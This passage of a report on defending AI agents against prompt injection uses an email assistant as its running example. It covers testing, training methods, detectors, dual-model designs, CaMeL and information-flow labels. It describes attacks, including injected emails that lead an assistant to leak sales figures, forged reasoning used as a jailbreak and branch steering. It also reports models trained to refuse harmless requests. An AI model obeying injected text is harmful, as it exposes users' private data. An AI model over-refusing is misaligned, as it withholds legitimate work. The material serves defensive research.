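If all 6,000 attempts were independent, the upper bound on p would be 0.05%. Treating each person as one trial gives 0.15%, which is safer because people tend to repeat their own ideas. But everyone attacked the same assistant, with the same model and instructions. The challenge therefore tested a sample of one email assistant, and for one trial without a success, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. The results are valuable to that assistant's owner as evidence about the people who attacked it, but they provide very little evidence about an assistant with other tools and another model.

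### Choosing tests for one application

For the employee's email assistant, a fixed benchmark is a sensible first step because it is quick and a bad result is enough to show that the assistant is vulnerable. A more informative test uses the assistant's own tools and a copy of its mailbox, with attacks aimed at the pairs of sources and sinks on its map. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. They also checked their successful attacks by hand, because automated judges make mistakes that an attacking program can learn to exploit.

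The formula for the upper bound also gives the number of cases a test needs. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks of the tested kind succeed, the assessor needs 299 independent cases without a success. The number rises to 2,995 for a claim of fewer than 0.1%. Running 100 injected texts 30 times each does not meet that standard because repeats of the same text don't count as independent cases, although they help show which texts work only occasionally. Any change to the model, tools or system prompt calls for a new test, because the old result applies to the previous version of the application.

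The assessor should run ordinary requests alongside the attacks, because an assistant that refuses to open any email would resist every injection in the mailbox. OpenAI checked that GPT-5.6's greater resistance had not come from refusing legitimate work. A low attack success rate is of little use to the employee if her assistant can no longer find a flight number and forward it.

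## Training the model and filtering its inputs

If testing shows that injections mislead the email assistant too often, its developer can mark outside text more clearly, switch to a model trained to ignore instructions in such text, or add a detector that looks for injections before the model reads them. Each measure makes the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but none limits what the assistant's tools can do if it does follow one.

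### Marking untrusted content

The easiest measure is to show the model which text came from outside. Microsoft's version is called spotlighting, and *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after a document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding rewrites the document in a format such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols and can be read by capable models. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

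Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents containing injected instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, about 60% of attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, but delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them badly because GPT-3.5 Turbo often decoded the text incorrectly, though GPT-4 performed well on most tasks.

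These were easy attacks on models that are now old. An attacker who learns which delimiters an application uses can imitate them, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting and suggest choosing new random marks for each request. Marked text still reaches the model through the same channel as its instructions. They compare this problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones and voices on the same line. Putting the tones at a separate frequency prevented accidental interference, but callers could still play the tones and make free calls.

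Google DeepMind later tested spotlighting on Gemini 2.0 against stronger attacks, which tried to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that spotlighting was only marginally successful, even against attacks that did not adapt to it. A warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to expose private information, worked much better. With that warning, the adaptive attack TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time. But the same warning could also stop the email assistant from sending the employee's flight number to her partner.

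### Training on an order of authority

Labels are more useful if a model has learned what they mean. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the most authority to the developer's system message, less to the user's messages, and the least to tool results.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different priority levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting ones, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, and trained a second model to write injections into search results. Resistance to attempts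 to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order precisely. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of responses that satisfy each level's instructions, starting with the system message, and let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Then

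Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it does not

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. Applied literally, this rule allows some prompt injections. If the employee asks the assistant to forward a flight number and a stranger's email asks for the sales figures, the assistant can do both without disobeying the employee. To prevent this, the developer needs a higher-ranked rule against such requests, or a model that gives instructions in tool results no authority, as in Wallace and colleagues' training. The second option is safer, but it causes problems when the employee wants the assistant to follow the steps in a document.

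Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions, which an attacking model kept revising against the latest trained version. Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models. These attackers succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model. The assignments used simple rules, such as keeping a password secret, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often an injected email would work. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2.

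After training, the model's chat answers won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. The loss would have been larger without training tasks that penalised needless refusals. In a version trained without them, a score for helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 77% to 61%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished model, and its attacks succeeded increasingly often as its training continued.

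This kind of training makes security depend on correct labelling. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to favour privileged text gives more influence to any text labelled as privileged. So the training helps the attacker when the employee pastes an outsider's text into her own request.

### Training on pairs of answers

*Meta-SecAlign* gives outside text its own label and trains the model to prefer one answer over another. Each training example starts with an ordinary request and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the data. The original model's answer to the clean request becomes the good answer, and its answer to the inserted instruction becomes the bad one. Training then minimises the loss used in direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from such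 pairs:

loss = −log σ(β[(log π(good) − log π(bad)) − (log π₀(good) − log π₀(bad))])

Here π(good) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the good answer after reading the injected text, and π₀(good) is the probability that the original model assigns to it. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model's preference for the good answer increases relative to the original model's.

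SecAlign, an earlier training method, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in many applications is the user's own request. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it. Meta-SecAlign varies the position and takes its training answers from the model itself instead of an outdated model. Llama 3.3 70B trained this way completed 84.5% of tasks, and the attack success rate was 1.9%, down from 14.7% before training. The rise in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, and its cause is unclear. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points.

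The 1.9% applies to fixed attacks. On another test, an attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% without the training. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this weakness to the loss. After reading an injection, the original model often prefers the bad answer, so the new model can improve on it by a wide margin while only slightly preferring the good answer. SecPO instead calculates π₀ from the clean text, where the original model strongly prefers the good answer. The new model must then prefer that answer more strongly to achieve the same margin. The change matters most for injections that had misled the original model.

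### Training against automated attackers

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that it trained only on simple injections. In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model, trains it on the strongest attacks found, and repeats this as the model improves. SecPO uses an attacking model that writes and revises injections, and trains on the best of 240 candidates.

When attackers had 800 attempts per task, they succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO training, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks. These results are strong evidence that training can make even a fairly small open model resist persistent attackers. But an attacker with that many attempts can still find a working injection for about one task in 11.

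Shi and colleagues had less success training Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Google DeepMind trained the model on injections that had worked and on safe answers to them. Across two tools and three attack programs, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5. On the calendar tool, the success rate of one program, which searched through unusual token sequences, fell from 98.6% to zero, but TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar, and TAP's success rate on email fell much further, to 53.6%.

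Shi and colleagues also reran 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0, and the success rate dropped from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. If they had used only this fixed test, without adaptive attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's resistance. They warn that they trained and tested with the same attack programs, so it is unknown how much the training protects against other methods. They call adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient".

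### Style as a clue to who is speaking

Trained models can still follow instructions in text labelled as a tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that this happens because models infer who is speaking partly from how the text sounds. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role it assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text under different labels, so the probes could only learn the effect of the label. But when real users' messages were labelled as tool results, the probes still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text.

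Ye and colleagues then tested whether style affects behaviour. They took harmful chat requests and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified compliance. On average, 61% of these attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 10% when another model rewrote the added text to remove the style but keep the argument. This experiment used forged reasoning, so it doesn't show that restyling an ordinary injected command would have the same effect.

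In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, the same ordinary command appeared with different text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% when they rated it most like user text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising where text comes from. That would explain why resistance to fixed attacks often disappears when attackers adapt. However, the probes covered only four open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may work differently. Guo and colleagues' model also resisted kinds of attack missing from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks. An assessor can allow for the effect of style by including test injections that read like the employee's own requests.

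### Separate detectors

A detector reads an email or web page before the main model does, and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. Some detectors are general language models with a suitable prompt, while others are small classifiers trained on examples.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. The best single text detector, which used GPT-4o, caught 28% of malicious passages, and all five text detectors combined caught 31%. They caught nearly all injections of some types that contained explicit instructions, but at most 8% of those that did not. Rewording one set of attacks to remove the explicit instructions cut the GPT-4o detector's catch rate from 70% to 36%. Checking screenshots helped with some attacks. GPT-4o caught 75% of malicious pop-ups from an image of the page, but only 1% from their text.

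Even a low false-alarm rate can add up when a page contains several passages. The combined detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of ordinary comments and bug reports. A page in this test had about seven such passages, so Liu and colleagues estimate that 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm, assuming errors are independent.

Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught. On emails and text messages, the combined detectors caught 71% of injections and flagged 3.5% of ordinary messages. Suppose 10 of the employee's next 10,000 emails contain injections. At those rates, the detectors would catch seven and flag about 350 harmless emails. The GPT-4o detector alone would catch five or six. It flagged none of the 173 ordinary messages in the test, but with so few messages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.7%, which would mean flagging about 170 harmless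 emails.

Detectors built on current models may do better, but OpenAI doubts that any detector can reliably catch a well-made injection from its text. It compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the email about a company restructuring, for example, the wording doesn't show whether the claimed authorisation is real. A detector would need information about who sent the email, what the user had asked for, and who owned the address that would receive the details.

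The application often has some of this information, so OpenAI's argument applies most strongly to detectors that see only the incoming text. Reviewers that compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request have more information to use.

### When defences interfere with each other

The NCSC and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommend several layers of defence. But layers can interfere with each other, as Chen, Li and colleagues found in *Defense Composer* (2026) when they combined 13 defences on AgentDojo.

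| Defences on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks designed for each combination succeeded 8.0% of the time against both, so four defences gave no more protection than two. Most of the four-defence agent's failures on ordinary tasks came from interactions between defences. For example, a cleaner could remove the evidence that a later check needed to approve a tool call, and added marks could corrupt a file name. Fixing these interactions raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the rate without any defences.

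### A lower rate and a boundary

Developers report large gains from safety training. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because this training makes the model refuse. At the per-attempt success rates OpenAI measured, an indirect injection sent to each of 10,000 mailboxes would succeed about 377 times against GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 times against GPT-6 Astra. The lower rate would protect hundreds of people from a leak, even if the training is not considered a security boundary.

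David C of the NCSC and Willison object to treating a low rate as a boundary. David C's point about guarantees applies however low the rate is. Willison has argued that a filter that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security, because attackers look for the ones that get through. A persistent attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18 against GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes the attack harder, but someone who can email the employee for free may still be able to make that many attempts.

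These positions overlap. OpenAI also recommends designing agents so that a successful manipulation does limited harm, and Shi and colleagues advise developers never to rely on training alone. The remaining disagreement is about how much authority an agent should have once its measured attack success rate is low. That rate largely determines the damage from an attack on many users, but when the target is one valuable mailbox, the attacker's persistence and the assistant's permissions matter more.

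### Choosing these controls for the email assistant

The developer should start with a model trained to resist injections, since the training adds no delay to requests and the best recent versions lose little usefulness. The application should then put all outside text in the role that the provider reserves for tool results, never in the system prompt.

Extra marking and reminders are most worth trying on weaker models. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text helped the original GPT-5 Mini. On the trained version, the extra measures they tested gave at most a small gain on fixed tests, with a greater loss of ability, and some worsened both test results and ability. However, when people adapted their attacks, a monitor on the model's output reduced their success from 11.7% to 7.1% of assignments.

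A detector is worth adding if it catches attacks that the model would otherwise follow and its false alarms do little harm. For example, the assistant could still summarise a flagged email but lose the ability to send messages until the employee starts a new conversation. Silently hiding every flagged email would do more harm, because the employee might miss a real message from a client.

Even when these controls perform well in tests, the next injection may still succeed, and an email that the detector lets through may still be unsafe. If the employer cannot accept a single leak of the sales figures, these controls are not enough to justify giving the assistant access to both the figures and an unrestricted tool for sending messages.

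## Limits enforced outside the model

An employer that cannot accept a single leak needs controls that work whatever the model outputs. A deterministic control is a check in ordinary software that follows fixed rules. The rules may be badly chosen, but the wording of an email cannot change how they apply. An assessor can judge such a control by assuming the worst case, in which a stranger decides everything the model outputs once it has read the stranger's text.

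### Tools, credentials and networks

Least privilege, the oldest of these controls, means giving a program only the access its task requires. For an agent, this starts with the tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that organises the files on a computer. Even with only a search command and a move command, a misled model could find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A narrow tool therefore has to restrict its inputs too, for instance by moving files only between the user's own folders.

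Credentials also need limits enforced outside the model. In a customer service system, for example, the server can refuse every request for another customer's data during a session, whichever order number the model supplies.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for an agent that writes Python to analyse a company database, and judge that it does not make the agent less useful. But the agent's answers and charts can still disclose data from the database. Sandboxes also do little to prevent the misuse of permitted functions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an agent allowed to send email can put confidential data in a plausible message.

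Network limits can restrict both where a request goes and what kind of request it is. In Codex, developers can list the permitted domains and HTTP methods, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The HTTP method distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. Allowing only fetches prevents many changes to outside systems, but the address of a fetched page can still carry data out. An approved site may also accept data from anyone, as in the Claude Cowork case.

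For tools that spend money, the software can cap the amount. The greatest possible loss is then

maximum loss = cap per call × number of calls

so a cap of $50 per refund still allows a loss of $10,000 if the agent can issue 200 refunds. The software has to limit the total as well. For tools that send messages, the equivalent is a list of permitted recipients.

All these limits are the same for every request. If the employee needs to write to a new client today, a recipient list that allows this also allows a misled assistant to write to that client tomorrow. Other designs set the limits for each request based on what the user asked for.

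### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's requests. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, stores outside text and runs the privileged model's tool calls.

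Suppose the employee asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2, without having received the text of the email or the summary.

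If an email contains an instruction to forward the sales figures, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The quarantined model may pass back an answer from a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is in the set. The controller must store any free text in a variable and show the model that calls tools only the variable's name.

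Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that shows outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A summary can also contain a persuasive request for the employee to paste private data elsewhere.

### Six designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put this proposal among six designs with a common principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so every design gives up the ability to do arbitrary tasks:

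- In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. The content can affect the inputs to those calls but cannot add a call.
- In map-reduce, a separate model instance reads each document and returns something restricted, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then affect only its own result.
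- The dual LLM pattern is Willison's.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a program that calls the tools and uses other models to process outside text.
- In context minimisation, the application removes the user's prompt from the context window before the model writes its answer. This helps against injections in the prompt itself.

They also apply some of these designs to an email and calendar assistant. The right sequence of actions seldom depends on what an email says, so they expect plan-then-execute to reduce usefulness only slightly. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to send a message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change what the message says.

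The danger is greater when the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, because the attacker is then the legitimate recipient. An injection could make the assistant search for extra confidential information and hide it in the reply. The dual LLM pattern has a similar weakness, since the quarantined model can put any private data it has received into the draft.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which adds checks on the data that passes between steps. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the flaw in his own design that CaMeL corrects. In his example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. Anyone who can write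 to the notes may be able to make it return a different address, and the controller will send the document there. The privileged model cannot detect the substitution because it never saw the notes.

For the employee's flight request, a CaMeL-style plan might look like this:

```
message = search_mail("flight itinerary")
number  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the flight number", message)
partner = look_up_contact("partner")
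send_message(to=partner, text=number)
```

The system would handle the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It has read no mail at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When the search returns the airline's message, the interpreter labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
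3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns a value. The program can require a particular format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tracks which values came from which others. The flight number came from an outsider's message, so it carries that message's labels. The partner's address came from the employee's contacts and has a trusted label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. A policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. This message passes. If the address had come from an email, the interpreter would block the call or ask the employee.

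The labels record whose text determined each input, information that an ordinary tool call lacks. They also solve the problem caused by strictly limiting the assistant's privileges to those of the author it is reading, because the plan authorises this one message before the airline's text comes in.

This design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the employee's request, and a smaller quarantined model could run on her own computer.

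### What the guarantee covers

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, so outside text cannot add a call. Data-flow security means that outside text cannot manipulate the inputs to those calls or the values that decide which branch of the plan runs. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity. CaMeL's labels and policies also protect data, but only where the policies cover it.

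Both parts assume that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy, that the labels are correct, and that someone writes suitable policies and keeps them up to date. Willison finds this last assumption worrying because he struggles to reason about such policies himself, even after two decades of work in application security.

Several attacks remain possible even if all the assumptions hold:

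- An outsider can put false content into a permitted field. A forged itinerary could make the assistant send the partner the wrong flight number, since the policy allows untrusted text in the body.
- An outsider can influence what the employee reads. A summary may contain a false claim or a request to contact a fraudster, and displaying it breaks no rule about tools.
- A private value can leak through the program's behaviour. If a program fetches an outside page once for every unpaid invoice, the server's owner can count the requests. Tallam and Miller recommend capping such loops or asking the user first. Errors and timing can leak information in similar ways.

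The guarantee does not cover an injection that the employee pastes into her own request. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, but that reintroduces a detector and its weaknesses.

### CaMeL's results

The most informative recent test covers attacks that aim to make the agent call the expected tool with a wrong input, such as a different recipient or location. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases. In each pair, the agent performs the same task once with clean data and once with data that an attacker has altered. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that the software runs.

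| Defence | Agent model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3.6-27B | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Spotlighting | Qwen3.6-27B | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| AuthorityFlow | Qwen3.6-27B | 82.6% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 0.7% |
| None | GPT-4o | 81.9% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-4o | 39.6% | 2.1% |

With Qwen3.6-27B, one of 144 attacks got past CaMeL, while 134 succeeded against the undefended agent. But CaMeL more than halved the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting did poorly, probably because many of these attacks consist of a false fact and contain no instruction for the model to ignore.

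AuthorityFlow, by Wang and colleagues, is a compromise. It uses the user's request to decide which sources may determine each value, then traces the values in a proposed call back to their sources. It keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but its analysis depends on a language model, so its 9% is a measured rate, like those of trained models and detectors.

Other estimates of the drop in task completion under CaMeL are lower. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* puts the loss for deterministic defences at up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on the same benchmark as 67%, but they cite an unrelated paper about poisoned training data for that figure, so it deserves little weight.

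Some of the lost tasks cannot be planned in advance. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever her colleague's email lists, a privileged model that is not allowed to read the email cannot plan the steps.

### Labels that reduce interruptions

Tracking data by label in this way is called information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. One kind of label records integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other kind records confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. If a summary draws on two files x and y, then

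readers(summary) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the employee and her finance colleague are allowed to read the sales figures, and the employee and a client are allowed to read the project plan. Then only the employee may read a summary of both.

Two rules cover most tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a call if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor any input that must be trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows data to be sent if every recipient is allowed to read it. A call that only sends data needs to satisfy just one rule. The employee can therefore ask the assistant to send her partner a private flight number, but a stranger's email cannot cause the same disclosure.

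One untrusted email in the context window makes every later decision untrusted. Fides, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides a tool's result behind a name only if showing it would tighten the restrictions on the context. The planner can also read a hidden result and accept the restrictions that follow. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model design in another way, by letting a helper that has read untrusted data call tools if the labels permit it.

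*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to such systems. They counted the tasks a defended agent completed with no human help, and compared the result with an undefended agent that needed no permission for anything. A cautious company would make the undefended agent ask before every consequential action. The fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

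TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that had to ask for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any. Adding labels and the two rules raised this to 35.5%. Fides reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, the paper's new design, reached 59.1%. Prudentia's planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval.

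Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the employee vouches for the email once and the assistant carries out all ten, whereas Fides would ask ten times. With o4-mini, this nearly halved total approvals, from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. But a single mistake can then do more harm, because the labels no longer restrict what an injection can do if the employee overlooks it when vouching for the email. The experiments assume that people never make this mistake.

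### Agents that operate websites

Rules for individual tools work less well on websites, because a click has no fixed effect. An agent that operates a computer also has to look at the screen to know where to click, and the screen may show text from an untrusted source.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write a complete plan with many branches for what might appear on the screen. During the run, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the software picks the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo.

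Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed far fewer tasks with the defence. Of 109 tasks it could complete without the defence, it completed 28% on the first attempt with the defence and 57% within five attempts. The 57% counts a task if any of the five attempts succeeded, so in practice someone would have to recognise the successful one.

The design prevents injected instructions from adding actions, but Foerster and colleagues found that it is vulnerable to what they call branch steering. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement made the quarantined model report something false, and the agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan to the attacker's website. Checking the page's code stopped this for simple advertisements but not for more complex ones. Altered images also got past a check by a second model.

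*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces outsiders' text, such as reviews and comments, with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded. On ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, they could not do tasks that required free text from an outsider, such as describing a requested feature, unless the user approved the text first.

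Someone has to mark which parts of a page come from outsiders. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules for each real website they labelled by hand. When a language model produced the rules from the page's structure, without seeing its text, it missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. The agent would see everything in the missed elements, so the guarantee doesn't hold with automatic labels. *Prismata* also derives labels automatically, but limits the effect of mistakes by only allowing a label's privileges to fall.

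Another control, *ceLLMate*, checks each of the browser's web requests against rules for the current task, such as permission to read an issue on GitLab but not to create an access token. It works with any agent and adds negligible delay. However, it doesn't track why the agent made a request, so if the employee's task allows the agent to buy something, a malicious review can still influence what it buys.

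*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks whether untrusted text could have influenced an agent's actions. Website operators label each part of a page with its integrity and permitted readers. If untrusted text could have influenced a click or form submission on a site where the user may have an account, the action needs approval. The agent may send data if no untrusted text influenced the decision, or if the receiving site is one of the data's permitted readers.

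The evaluation of SPIDES used 28 imitation websites, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever a model read an outsider's text, the test let the attacker choose the model's output. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, which completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. It required 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data moves from one website to another, required 0.22, but between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded. Most of the extra approvals therefore seem necessary for protection that SOPGuard lacks. For example, SOPGuard does not stop an agent from taking a customer's private details from a shop's website and posting them in a public review on the same site.

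No attacks succeeded against content masking in the WASP test, but between 4.6% and 6.8% did in this test because the new attacks included false data. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can still make the agent choose the wrong item.

The zero for SPIDES follows from its rules if the labels are correct and a person rejects every dangerous request. Few websites are likely to provide such labels yet. The labels also specify readers only by website, so they cannot always distinguish between authorised and unauthorised people on the same site.

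### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI uses narrower controls in ChatGPT that need no cooperation from websites. One of these, Safe Url, deals with leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

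Safe Url therefore checks the exact address. OpenAI maintains an index of public web pages, which its crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. If an address is in the index, it existed independently of the user's conversation and is unlikely to contain their private data, so the agent may open it automatically. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before the agent opens the address. In its later account, OpenAI says the user can also see what information would be sent. In ChatGPT's research tool, Safe Url applies to searches as well as page visits.

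The guarantee covers only private data in the web address itself. The page that opens may still contain false information or injections. The guarantee also doesn't clearly cover leaks like the one Ayush Paul demonstrated with Claude's web tool, where the choice of which ordinary links to open revealed the data.

Lockdown Mode is a single optional setting that blocks many ways for data to leave the system. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it also turns off agent mode, the research tool, file downloads and images from the web. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, which removes one part of his lethal trifecta, the ability to communicate externally.

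With Lockdown Mode on, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still enter the context window and produce a wrong answer. The setting doesn't affect memory or Codex's network access, and users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents all leaks, because data may escape through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

The apps matter most for an email assistant. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks apps from making changes that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable apps, and an administrator chooses which actions stay available. If the administrator lets the assistant send email to any address, the simplest way to leak the sales figures is still open. OpenAI advises against allowing such actions unless the organisation is sure that no attacker can see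 their effects.

### What the email assistant would lose

The developer can apply the same ideas to the employee's assistant. Each control in the table is considered on its own, assuming the model has been fully misled.

| Control | Completed actions it rules out | What an outsider can still achieve | Useful tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only to approved contacts | Messages to strangers | False or confidential messages to contacts; leaks through web requests | Writing to new clients |
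| Access to one project folder | Leaks of other files | Leaks of that project's files and of mail | Questions that need other files |
| Stored web pages only, with no live searches | Leaks through page addresses and search terms | Leaks through messages | Current prices, news and timetables |
| Automatic opening of indexed addresses only | Page visits that put private data in a new address | Leaks through messages, and possibly through the choice of page | Opening new or personal links without a warning |
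| Plan fixed before any outside text is read | Calls that the employee's request did not need | False values in planned calls | Following the steps in an email |
| Plan plus a trusted-recipient policy | Also, messages to an address taken from outside text | False content in messages to the right person | Writing to an address found in an email without approval |
| Permitted-reader labels on all data sent | Sending data to people not entitled to read it | False content from sources that the recipient may read | Sharing private data with anyone new without approval |

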